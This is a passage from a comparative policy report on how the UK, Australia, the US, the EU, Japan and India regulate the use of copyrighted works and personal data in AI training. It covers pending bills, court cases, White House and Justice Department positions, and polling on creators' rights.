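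Investment is a stronger pressure for looser rules in Australia than it was in Britain. British ministers were weighing a general hope that looser rules would attract AI companies, while Australian ministers had requests from specific companies for a specific change, with large sums attached. That difference most likely explains why the Australian government was considering an opt-out by September 2026, after ruling out an exception in October 2025 and condemning uncontrolled training as theft in July 2026.

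### Which outcomes the two countries reached

| Outcome | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Unclear. Ministers said they didn't need to choose between creators and AI companies | Yes. Albanese, July 2026 |
| Blocked reform | Yes. Ministers dropped the opt-out in March 2026 | Not yet. Two opt-out proposals were still under consideration |
| Bill introduced | In effect. The Lords voted for a disclosure duty as an amendment | No |
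| Law passed | No. Parliament only made ministers publish a report and an assessment | No |
| Law enforced | No new law to enforce | No new law to enforce |

Calling the British case a blocked reform involves some judgement, because the government never introduced a bill to create the opt-out and left itself free to propose something else. But it had formally consulted the public on the plan as its preferred option and then withdrew its support, which goes further than a delay. Creators got this result even though the government never took their side.

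Australian creators got the strongest statement but, so far, have weaker protection than British creators. Rowland's decision in October 2025 doesn't count as a blocked reform, because she rejected an advisory body's idea that her own government had never proposed. The statement also did little to bind the government, since less than a year later ministers who had promised certainty were considering a similar rule under another name.

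The hypothesis held in Britain, although creators' organisations, the Lords and a weak economic case probably did more than the general public to block the change. In Australia the outcome is still undecided. The quota would be a clear counterexample if Parliament passed it, because it would loosen the rules against the wishes of most voters and pay many creators nothing. The collective scheme would be harder to classify, since it would end the permission rule but provide the payment people also say they want. If ministers withdrew both proposals while the investment offers were still available, that would support the hypothesis more strongly than the British retreat did, because they would be giving up investment they believed they could get.

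## Testing the prediction in the United States

British and Australian creators gain when their governments do nothing, because companies there already need permission for most commercial training. In the United States it isn't clear whom inaction favours, because judges are still deciding how far fair use covers AI training. Congress could settle the matter with a statute but hasn't. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, concluded in November 2026 that federal copyright law still applied to AI only through existing doctrine. In 2025, more than three-quarters of Republicans and Democrats told pollsters that companies should have to show the government, on request, how they trained their AI.

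### Five proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have written at least five proposals that would restrict AI training or make it more transparent, and four of those five have sponsors from both parties.

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Sponsors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | Show a copyright owner, on demand, the training records that cover the owner's works | Two Democrats and two Republicans in the Senate; one of each in the House | In committee |
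| CLEAR Act | Tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works it used | One Democratic and one Republican senator | Introduced February 2026 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Get consent before training on a person's data or copyrighted work | One Republican and one Democratic senator | Introduced July 2025 |
| COPIED Act | Leave labels of origin on works, and get consent before training on labelled ones | Two Democratic senators and one Republican | In committee since April 2025 |
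| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Get permission before training on copyrighted works, and open its records to owners | One Republican senator | Discussion draft |

The TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act are both disclosure rules, but they put the work on different people. Under the TRAIN Act, a novelist who suspects that a company trained on her book could demand its records through an administrative subpoena without suing first. She would have to swear that she believed in good faith that the company had used her work. The subpoena would cover only works that she owns or controls, according to PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content*. The oath may be an obstacle for writers who don't know whether a company used their work. In the ALCS survey of British writers, 77 per cent didn't know whether anyone had used their work for training.

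The CLEAR Act would spare copyright owners from guessing whether a developer trained on their work. Developers would have to file a notice at least 30 days before releasing a model commercially, and owners could sue a developer that failed to give notice of their works (IPWatchdog, *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, 2026). The work of identifying copyrighted material would therefore fall on developers, who have the training files. The amount of work would depend on how detailed a notice must be, because most text on the web has a copyright owner. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which lobbies for strong intellectual property rights, supports the Act but wants to ensure that penalties are large enough to deter companies from ignoring the rule.

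Neither bill would make training unlawful. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would go further by letting people sue a company that trained on their work or personal data without consent. It comes closest to what people tell pollsters they want and would protect ordinary users as well as novelists.

The COPIED Act, from Democrats Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich and Republican Marsha Blackburn, would bar developers from removing labels that record where a digital file came from, or from training on labelled work without consent. In practice this would resemble a legally enforceable opt-out, because owners who didn't label their work would gain no protection. *2025 Developments (2025)*, a yearly review of copyright law, lists record labels, news publishers and songwriters among the bill's supporters and records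 that the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on 9 April 2025.

Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, also wrote the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she published as a discussion draft on 18 March 2026. Under the draft, copying or processing copyrighted works without authorisation to train or develop AI would not count as fair use (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The draft also includes the TRAIN Act's subpoenas. But copyright is a small part of the draft, which is nearly 300 pages long and also covers children's safety, political bias in chatbots, layoffs and electricity bills.

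The breadth of Blackburn's draft bill brought her allies, but also opponents who might have ignored a bill about copyright alone. Of the 23 supporters that her office named in April, 10 represent creators or copyright owners, and most of the others are concerned with children's safety or the risks of advanced AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacks both the fair use clause and a plan to have the Department of Energy study nationalisation. The law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* judged that the draft was unlikely to advance in its current form but that parts of it, including some disclosure of training data, might return in narrower bills.

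The other proposals have also made little progress. The TRAIN Act had not received a hearing or vote when Ropers Majeski's *Prompting Protection* compared it with the CLEAR Act in 2026. AIP's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the CLEAR Act after its introduction.

Congress can act on AI when it wants to. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets sexual images published without the subject's consent, became law in May 2025. The NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously, according to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026). Both deal with how people use AI systems after they are built, and a developer could comply with either without changing much about how it gathers training text. The White House also supports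 a federal rule on voices and likenesses, but it has told Congress to stay out of the training issue.

### What the White House wants

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn's draft, says that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". It acknowledges that others disagree and asks Congress to do nothing that would affect how the courts resolve the question. It also asks Congress to consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing on a price. But it says such a law should not address whether or when a company needs a licence.

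Nobody has to buy this collective licence, so its price would depend on the courts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that judges will rule against it, and that it would then owe a group of publishers $10 million. A licence that removes the risk is worth about $3 million to it (0.3 × $10 million). If the Supreme Court ruled that training is fair use, the licence would be worth nothing for training, however many publishers bargained together. They could still sell what a crawler can't reach, such as articles behind a paywall. A right to bargain is therefore worth little to creators unless the developer would lose something by refusing a deal.

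The administration does accept one limit on training data. It wants Congress to affirm that existing privacy protections for children apply to AI, including limits on collecting their data to train models.

Trump had given his own reasons in July 2025. TheWrap's *Trump Says It Is 'Not Do-able' for AI Companies to Pay* quotes him as saying that a company can't run a successful AI programme if it has to pay for every article or book, that people don't violate copyright by learning from a book they read, and that China isn't paying.

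The Justice Department made the argument in court on 1 September 2026, when it filed a brief in Manhattan supporting OpenAI against *The New York Times* and other copyright owners. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this was apparently the first time the US government had taken a position in the AI training cases. The judge doesn't have to follow the brief. The argument in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) has four steps.

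1. A court has to judge each use of a work separately, so copying an article to train a model is one use and anything the model later writes is another.
2. Training has a different purpose from the article. The newspaper wants to inform readers, while the developer wants a program that has learned statistical patterns in language.
3. Harm to the newspaper's market counts only if the public gets a substitute that reproduces the newspaper's own expression. Training shows the public nothing, and a new text on the same subject isn't a copy.
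4. Whatever harm remains is smaller than the public benefit from AI.

The third step matters most to writers, because it excludes the harm many of them fear, a flood of cheap competing books. One federal judge and the Copyright Office had thought that such a flood could count against a developer. To argue that it shouldn't, the department cites Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and who didn't owe him damages whenever she published something. Trump had made the same comparison with a human reader. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that learning from a book is itself theft, but a weaker one to the worry about volume, because Didion could write only as much as one person can.

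The department also argued that compulsory licensing would hurt small companies, because perhaps only the largest companies could afford the fees, and that established newspapers would collect most of the money. It did not repeat Trump's claim that paying everyone is impossible. In a footnote, it took no position on whether licensing would be feasible, but said that requiring it would at least slow innovation and help foreign competitors.

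In October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group that technology companies fund, asked the Trump administration to oppose large class actions and heavy damages in AI copyright cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). The brief came ten months later and focuses on fair use. It is hard to attribute the brief to the group's request, because Trump had sided with the companies on copyright three months before the group made it.

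In March the White House told Congress to leave fair use to the courts. In September the Justice Department told a court that any wholesale rewriting of copyright for new technology is "best left to the People and their elected representatives". The two positions are consistent for someone who believes the law already allows training, because neither branch would then need to change anything. But a voter who wants a rule requiring permission for training would find that the administration had told each branch to leave the change to the other.

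### Republican senators on the other side

Some of the strongest criticism of AI training in Congress comes from the president's own party. On 16 July 2025 Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing called "Too Big to Prosecute?". *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies' Mass Theft* (McDermott, 2025) reports his call for Congress to act. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer who testified, accused AI companies of the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in the country's history, and the thriller writer David Baldacci said he felt as if someone had stolen everything he had created. Later that month, Trump said that paying for all the material used to train AI was impractical.

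Blackburn's disagreement is more awkward because she presents her draft, even in its name, as Trump's agenda in legal form, yet on copyright it does the reverse of what he asked. Proskauer's *White House AI framework stakes out national policy position* finds the two plans similar in direction, since both include a single national rulebook and protection for minors, but notes that Blackburn would amend the Copyright Act instead of leaving the question of AI training to the courts. She has local reasons for this, since Tennessee has a large music industry and the Nashville Songwriters Association International supports her draft.

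A few dissenting Republicans can stop a bill much more easily than they can pass one. In the Congress elected in 2024, the Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting the independents who vote with them. If every Democrat agreed, four Republicans were enough to strike a clause from a bill by majority vote. Overcoming a filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, took 13 Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto took 20, as well as two-thirds of the House. Chen, writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, lists a veto among the risks facing the TRAIN Act.

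### State laws, and attempts to override them

States have passed laws while Congress has not, but federal law limits what states can do. The Copyright Act overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, so California can require disclosure about training but can't simply give novelists a veto over it.

California's training data law, AB 2013, came into force on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop it, including whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information. Andrea Bartz would learn from such a summary that a company had used a collection of books, but probably not whether hers was in it. The law requires much less disclosure than the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts would.

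Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the law. xAI argues that the law violates its constitutional rights to free speech, property and due process, and that its data are trade secrets (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*). On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional, according to Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator*. The company appealed. In mid-2026 CAIDP, a group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a decision later that year and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

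Tennessee protected voices and likenesses instead, with the ELVIS Act of 2024. The act doesn't regulate training, but it became an issue in the first federal attempt to override state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to put a moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Blackburn suspected the wording would cancel protections for creators. Cruz said it would not affect the ELVIS Act, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Blackburn still came out against the final version, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Hawley had already promised to strip it out, according to the Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

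Public opinion on copyright alone doesn't explain the vote, because senators also wanted to keep state laws on children, privacy and consumer fraud. But that September, Blackburn named creators among her reasons for defending state laws, saying Congress "has proven incapable of passing legislation that is going to protect content" (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025).

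Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but a president can't cancel a state law by order, so he needed Congress or the courts. The administration's March 2026 framework asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development at all. In June, a bipartisan group of House members led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013 among them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, which had support from Democrats, would have suspended the only American law that makes AI companies publish information about their training data, with no federal rule on the subject to replace it.

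Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake". After that criticism, the same members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with a narrower override, according to *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and also override state laws.

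Carson's group supports Blackburn's draft, even though that draft would also override state rules on AI development. The Alliance for Secure AI supports it too. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". These groups don't appear to oppose an override in principle, but they want strong federal rules in exchange. That gives creators a chance to seek a disclosure rule, which Congress could offer as part of the exchange.

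### The case against new copyright rules

Some digital rights advocates, as well as companies, oppose a permission rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that often opposes both governments and technology companies, filed a brief in the OpenAI case on 30 October 2026. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, McSherry and Noble (2026) object to portraying the dispute as authors against Big Tech, saying that a ruling on fair use would also affect billions of people who aren't in the case, including researchers, journalists, artists and people with disabilities.

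The Blackburn draft covers copying or processing a work to develop AI, and AI includes much more than commercial chatbots. A university that trains a small model to trace the spread of a phrase through old newspapers, or a charity that trains one to describe pictures to blind readers, might need permission from every owner. Congress could write exemptions for them, but fair use saves it from having to foresee every such case. That flexibility is the main thing EFF would lose.

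Others think a permission rule would entrench the companies it is meant to restrain. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told S&P Global that Blackburn's clause might exempt existing models, "locking in an oligopoly that would control all future AI" (*Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability*, 2026). Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* predicts that a court ruling against fair use would have the same effect and would wipe out the smaller developers who give their models away. This is plausible, since few start-ups could match what OpenAI pays News Corp. A collective licence that charged a share of revenue would weaken the objection, because a small developer would then pay little.

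The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, had already argued the opposite. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) argued in June that licensing supports innovation and does not obstruct it. He also wrote that fair use was at issue in most of the more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies. The existing licences are evidence that companies can buy at least some of what they need, but not that anyone could license the whole web.

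The objections about the public's freedoms and about oligopoly apply to permission rules but have little force against disclosure. Under the CLEAR Act, a university or start-up would have some extra paperwork, but it wouldn't need anyone's consent or have to pay for a licence. The Copyright Alliance backs both disclosure bills, and in its February statement on the CLEAR Act it cited an "urgent need for transparency" (Copyright Alliance (2026)). The serious argument against disclosure is xAI's, that a list of sources is a trade secret. Respondents in the Program for Public Consultation's survey heard a version of this argument and still supported disclosure to the government.

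### Why agreement has produced no statute

Part of the answer is that even very popular changes to federal policy fail more often than not, as Gilens and Page found. A disclosure law passed in 2027 would still fall within the four years they allowed for a change to happen after a poll.

Other reasons are specific to this dispute. The president opposes a statute on training, and his party controlled both houses when members introduced all of these bills. Cautious members can also use the lawsuits as an excuse to wait, and creators may prefer a court victory to a compromise in Congress. At a House hearing on 30 June 2026, leaders of both parties on the Judiciary Committee spoke of protecting creative industries without creating unnecessary barriers to AI. Sean Astin, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told them, "Opt-out isn't consent". The hearing led to no immediate legislation. Few voters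 were going to punish members for that, because campaigns about AI in 2026 were mostly about data centres, jobs and children.

Every bill that hasn't become law lapses when the new Congress sits in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses, which should make hearings and committee votes easier to get, but the Senate filibuster and Trump's veto will remain. The choices Giella lists include leaving the question to the courts, voluntary or collective licensing, compulsory licences and opt-outs.

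Trump is much more likely to sign some of these choices than others. He has already proposed protection for collective bargaining, which would cost AI companies little. He would probably veto anything like Blackburn's fair use clause, because it would settle whether training is fair use, and he wants Congress to leave that question alone. A disclosure rule lies in between, because it would leave the question open but help copyright owners find out whom to sue. Its best chance may be as part of a larger bargain, in which Congress overrides state AI laws, as the White House and the companies want, and writes a stronger version of California's rule into federal law. Congress could also override state laws without requiring disclosure, as the June draft would have done.

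Of the five outcomes used for every country here, the federal government has reached "bill introduced". It also has one blocked reform, because the Senate removed the moratorium, though creators were only one of the reasons. California has reached "law passed", but xAI is still contesting whether the state may enforce the law. Congress has therefore behaved roughly as the hypothesis predicts, stopping a looser rule by a huge margin and leaving every stricter one unfinished. California is a mild counterexample, since its law requires only a summary from companies. The hypothesis fits the administration worst, because the Justice Department supported OpenAI in court even though voters of both parties lean towards creators.

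## Testing the prediction in the European Union, Japan and India

Japan wrote its rules on the computer analysis of copyrighted works in 2018 and the European Union in 2019, several years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both let companies copy works for analysis without asking first, so leaving the law unchanged favours AI developers there, whereas it works against them in Britain and Australia. If public opinion blocks looser rules more easily than it produces stricter ones, these early exceptions should have survived later objections. India had no such rule and began drafting one in 2025, when the dispute was already public.

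The national polls on training data described earlier come from the United States, Britain and Australia. For Japan and India, the evidence mostly covers what organised groups and consultation respondents want. The most relevant European figure is about personal data.

### Japan's exception of 2018

Japan's parliament passed Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act in May 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019. It lets anyone use a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses, and it gives data analysis as an example. Training a model to predict the next word of a novel doesn't count as enjoying it, so a company may copy the novel for training, even for profit, without asking or paying. The novelist cannot opt out. Her main protection is that the exception doesn't apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

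The article rests on the idea that authors earn their living from people who enjoy their work, so a copy that nobody reads does not reduce their income. This is reasonable for a program that counts words in old newspapers but less convincing for a model that produces illustrations for the same clients as the artists whose work was copied. Japanese creators objected on that ground once image generators became popular. In a 2023 survey by an association of Japanese arts workers, about 94 per cent of nearly 27,000 respondents were worried about harm from AI. They chose to take part, so the figure describes worried creators and not the Japanese public.

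The government clarified the exception instead of changing it. A panel of the Agency for Cultural Affairs drafted guidance, received about 25,000 public comments on it, and published the final version in March 2024. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but it narrows the exception in three ways.

1. A developer who trains a model further on one illustrator's pictures, so that it will reproduce their creative expression, is partly aiming at enjoyment and falls outside the exception.
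2. Copying a database that its owner sells for analysis may cause unreasonable harm, and so may getting round a website's block on AI crawlers if the owner appears to be planning to sell such a database.
3. A developer who knowingly collects works from pirate sites is more likely to be responsible if the model later produces infringing copies.

This doesn't help an illustrator in Osaka whose drawings are among billions of pictures in a general collection. She may have a claim if someone trains a small model on her drawings alone in order to copy them. But the guidance confirms that copyright doesn't protect a style as such, so she would have to show that the model's pictures share her actual expression.

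The exception remains in force, but large rights holders still dispute how far it goes. In October 2025 a trade body whose members include Studio Ghibli wrote to OpenAI about Sora 2, a video generator whose users had been making clips that resembled Japanese characters. It asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission and argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance.

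### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions for text and data mining. One covers scientific research and has no opt-out. The other, Article 4, covers everyone else, including AI companies. The panel discussion *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025) lists its conditions: the developer must have lawful access to the work, may keep copies only as long as the analysis requires, and may not mine the work if the owner has expressly reserved that right. For material on the public web, owners must make this reservation in machine-readable form.

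The 2019 directive's mining exception attracted little attention outside specialist circles. Tens of thousands of people marched against the directive in German cities, but they were protesting against a different article, which they feared would make platforms filter everything users uploaded. Rendle, a copyright lawyer, thinks legislators probably didn't have generative AI in mind. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, complains that the exceptions put the burden of opting out on copyright owners and include no payment.

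Neither the directive nor the courts have fully settled what counts as an opt-out. A German photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that builds image collections for AI training, after it copied one of his pictures from a stock photo site. The site's terms banned automated programs in ordinary sentences that didn't mention AI. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but added that the ban would probably have been a valid opt-out from the general exception. An appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, and took a stricter view of whether a machine could have read the ban when LAION copied the picture. To be safe, a photographer therefore has to use a technical signal such as robots.txt.

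### What the AI Act makes companies publish

When EU lawmakers negotiated the AI Act, they knew that companies were training chatbots on copyrighted works, yet they built on the 2019 copyright exception rather than repealing or narrowing it. Under the 2024 Act, companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for detecting and respecting opt-outs, and must publish a summary of their training content.

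The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes what the summary should contain: the public and private datasets the company used, a list of the large public ones, the names of its crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped. Small companies may list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

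A large company that scraped 500,000 domains would list 50,000 of them, while a small company that scraped the same number would list 1,000. A national newspaper would appear on either list, but a photographer's small website probably wouldn't. Andrea Bartz might see Books3 on the list of public datasets, but a general description of the private ones probably wouldn't reveal that a company had bought and scanned her novels. The Commission recommends that companies answer owners who ask about particular domains, but doesn't require it.

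This is a binding disclosure rule that goes further than California's law. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gained powers to enforce it in August 2026. The rule is the clearest case so far of a government adopting a stricter rule on training data, which should be difficult if the hypothesis is right. Publishers and authors' groups lobbied for it, and Parliament's negotiators pressed for it in 2023, before the first polls on the question. The wider public may have approved, but there is little sign that it was asking for the rule.

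### Parliament, the Commission and the governments

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted for much more, with 460 in favour, 71 against and 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The resolution isn't binding, and Parliament can't propose a law itself.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) asks for an itemised list of every copyrighted work a company trained on, whereas the AI Act requires only a summary. If a company failed to provide the list, courts would presume that it had used the work unless it proved otherwise. This would help the many writers who can't tell whether anyone has trained on their books. Members also described existing opt-outs as "often impractical" and wanted the EU's intellectual property office to keep a central list of them. They called for fair payment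 but opposed a global licence in return for a flat fee, insisting that owners stay free to refuse and to set their own price.

In its reply, the Commission promised to "explore" several of these ideas but committed to none. It is studying a registry where owners could record their opt-outs, with software that recognises a work from its content. The software would help with copies that owners don't control, such as a photograph that someone else has reposted. CMS's *Is the EU's copyright legislation fit for purpose in the AI context?* (2026) reports that the Commission asked for evidence in May as part of a review of the 2019 directive. The Commission then opened another consultation, which closed on 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

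National governments joined in that month. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) counted 11 countries on 17 November. Three days later, Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, counted 15, including France, Poland and Spain. On 3 December, 13 countries asked the Commission to consider giving creators a legal right to payment when someone uses their works to develop AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026). The numbers differ, perhaps because governments signed different texts.

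These numbers matter because most EU laws need the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Fifteen countries would be just enough to meet the first condition, and 13 would be two short. The second condition is within reach because Germany, France, Spain and Poland together have about 53 per cent of the population. This assumes that each government agrees with its culture minister, although an economy minister may want to attract AI companies. The governments also can't vote until the Commission proposes something. But Germany, France, Spain and Poland could already stop any attempt to loosen the rules, because four countries with more than 35 per cent of the population can block a law.

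In its call for evidence, the Commission said it wanted to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI companies to get content. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by Open Future, a think tank that favours open access to knowledge, points out that these aims conflict, because stronger opt-outs make data harder to get and broader exceptions leave owners unpaid. Open Future argues that individual licences can't solve this, because the biggest developers sign them with the biggest owners and nearly everyone else is left out. It proposes collective payment instead. Mistral, a French AI company, has also called for a European levy to fund creators, which would give AI companies legal certainty in return.

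No comparable EU-wide poll shows which of these options Europeans would choose. Euroconsumers (2026), a federation of consumer groups, asked the Commission to keep and strengthen a broad data-mining exception. It describes itself as the voice of millions of consumers, but it is reporting its own position, not survey results.

### The first case at the EU's top court

The Court of Justice could change the legal position faster than legislators can. In its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, complains that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court his advisory opinion on 3 November 2026. The court has not yet ruled, and it often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

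Advocate General Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles (CJEU, *Abogado General Szpunar*, 2026). In case the court disagreed, he added that the mining exception does, as a rule, allow companies to train on protected works. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he reasons that training involves copying works, that this copying counts as text and data mining, and that the exception passes the "three-step test" in copyright treaties. That test allows an exception only in special cases that don't conflict with the normal sale of the work and don't unreasonably harm the owner. PACE had doubted that the exception passes this test. Szpunar describes some of his views on training as provisional.

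He was much tougher on answers that draw on live web pages. If a user asks about a flood, a chatbot can report which river burst its banks and when, because nobody owns facts. But it may infringe the publisher's rights if it retells a reporter's account so recognisably that the user no longer needs the article, or if it gets round a paywall. The provider would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business, or if it had taken no credible steps to prevent the copying.

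A Munich court drew a similar distinction in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI because the company's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. It held that the mining exception didn't cover memorisation. The judgment was open to appeal. If the Court of Justice agrees with Szpunar, publishers will be in a stronger legal position over what chatbots produce, but a rule requiring permission for training will need new legislation.

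### Europeans' posts and photographs

Public objections to the use of personal data could influence AI development more directly, because every EU country has a data protection regulator. In June 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Europeans that it would train AI on their public posts. It relied on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. After campaigners complained, the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, asked the company to delay the training, and it did.

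In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators jointly advised that legitimate interests can justify AI training if the company has a genuine and lawful interest, needs the data for it, and the rights of the people whose data it uses do not outweigh that interest. Meta began training on 27 May 2025, more than 11 months after it had agreed to wait. It had added clearer notices and a simpler objection form, and it left out private messages and the accounts of under-18s. On 23 May a Cologne court had refused a German consumer group's urgent request to stop the training, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

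The result was an opt-out rule for personal data, with the same gap as the opt-out for creative works. A user can object to Meta's use of her own posts, but Meta may still train on a public photograph of her that a friend posts.

Noyb, an Austrian privacy group that had threatened to sue Meta, commissioned a survey of 1,000 German Meta users in 2025. Only 7 per cent wanted Meta to train on their data. Noyb had an obvious interest in the result, and more people might accept training than want it. Still, the figure shows how much the default matters. If, hypothetically, 10 per cent of users objected under the opt-out, Meta could train on the posts of 90 users in every 100, compared with 7 if it needed permission and only those who wanted the training agreed.

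Objections therefore changed the timing and the terms, but not the outcome. The Irish regulator got more from X, Elon Musk's social network. After the regulator went to court, X agreed in 2024 to stop training its chatbot Grok on some of the European posts it had collected. The regulator opened a full inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. It did not have to measure public opinion in either case. These cases support the prediction that unorganised users do badly against organised companies unless an existing body acts for them.

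The Commission then proposed to ease the rules for developers. Its "digital omnibus" of 19 November 2025 would write into data protection law that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, unless another law requires consent. They would still have to weigh people's rights and let anyone object. The omnibus would also allow some sensitive data, such as health details, to remain if a company can't remove it without disproportionate effort. Privacy groups attacked the plan. The provision on legitimate interests would mostly confirm what regulators and the Cologne court had already accepted, so it would loosen the rules less than the protests suggested, though it would make them harder to tighten again. The omnibus needed the approval of both Parliament and the national governments, which gave opponents two chances to block it.

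### India's licence without a veto

An eight-member committee in India took the opposite approach to the European Parliament, which wanted owners to be able to refuse. The Indian government's industry department (DPIIT) published the committee's working paper, subtitled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment", on 8 December 2025. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that the committee rejected both a mining exception and a wider version of India's narrower equivalent of fair use. It also rejected voluntary licensing, the option creators preferred, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

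Under the committee's plan, a developer could train on any work to which it had lawful access. Once its product became commercial, it would pay royalties to a central body, which would share them among copyright owners (Convergence Now's *Is India About to Make AI Pay for Copyrighted Content?*). The royalty would depend on the developer's revenue (Fox Mandal's *AI Training*, 2025). Creators could not opt out.

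A writer's payment would depend on the rate and the number of works that share the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns ₹1 billion in India and pays 2 per cent. Divided equally among two million works, the resulting ₹20 million would come to ₹10 each, about 11 US cents. Payments this small would support the worry of an Australian focus group participant that creators might get one cent. A developer that gave its model away would presumably owe little or nothing.

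The table compares what happens to someone who does nothing under each of these rules.

| Rule | May a company train on her material? | Can she refuse? | Is she paid? | Judgements it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, copyright | Yes | No | No | None |
| EU, copyright | Yes | Yes, with a signal machines can read | No | Permission, with silence counted as a yes, and part of disclosure |
| EU, Meta's use of public posts | Yes | Yes, by objecting or making posts private | No | Permission, with silence counted as a yes |
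| India, proposed | Yes, with lawful access | No | Yes, once the product is commercial | Payment |

The Indian plan matches the songwriter's position in the Bartz example, but it would offend the librarian, whose only objection was that nobody had asked. The plan gives creators no credit. To share out the money, the central body would need some record of what developers had used, but this would serve as disclosure to owners only if they could see it.

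Creators and AI companies can describe the Indian committee's plan very differently. According to LexBlog, the British government's March 2026 report described it as a broad mining exception with royalties attached, while its Indian title calls it a licence. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main trade body, formally dissented and wanted an exception without compulsory payment. The plan would take away creators' veto and developers' free use, so neither side had much reason to defend it. The government had asked for comments within 30 days and was still considering the proposal in March 2026. The proposal was still a working paper, so on the outcome scale used for the other countries, India had not yet reached the stage of introducing a bill.

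### Whether early rules last

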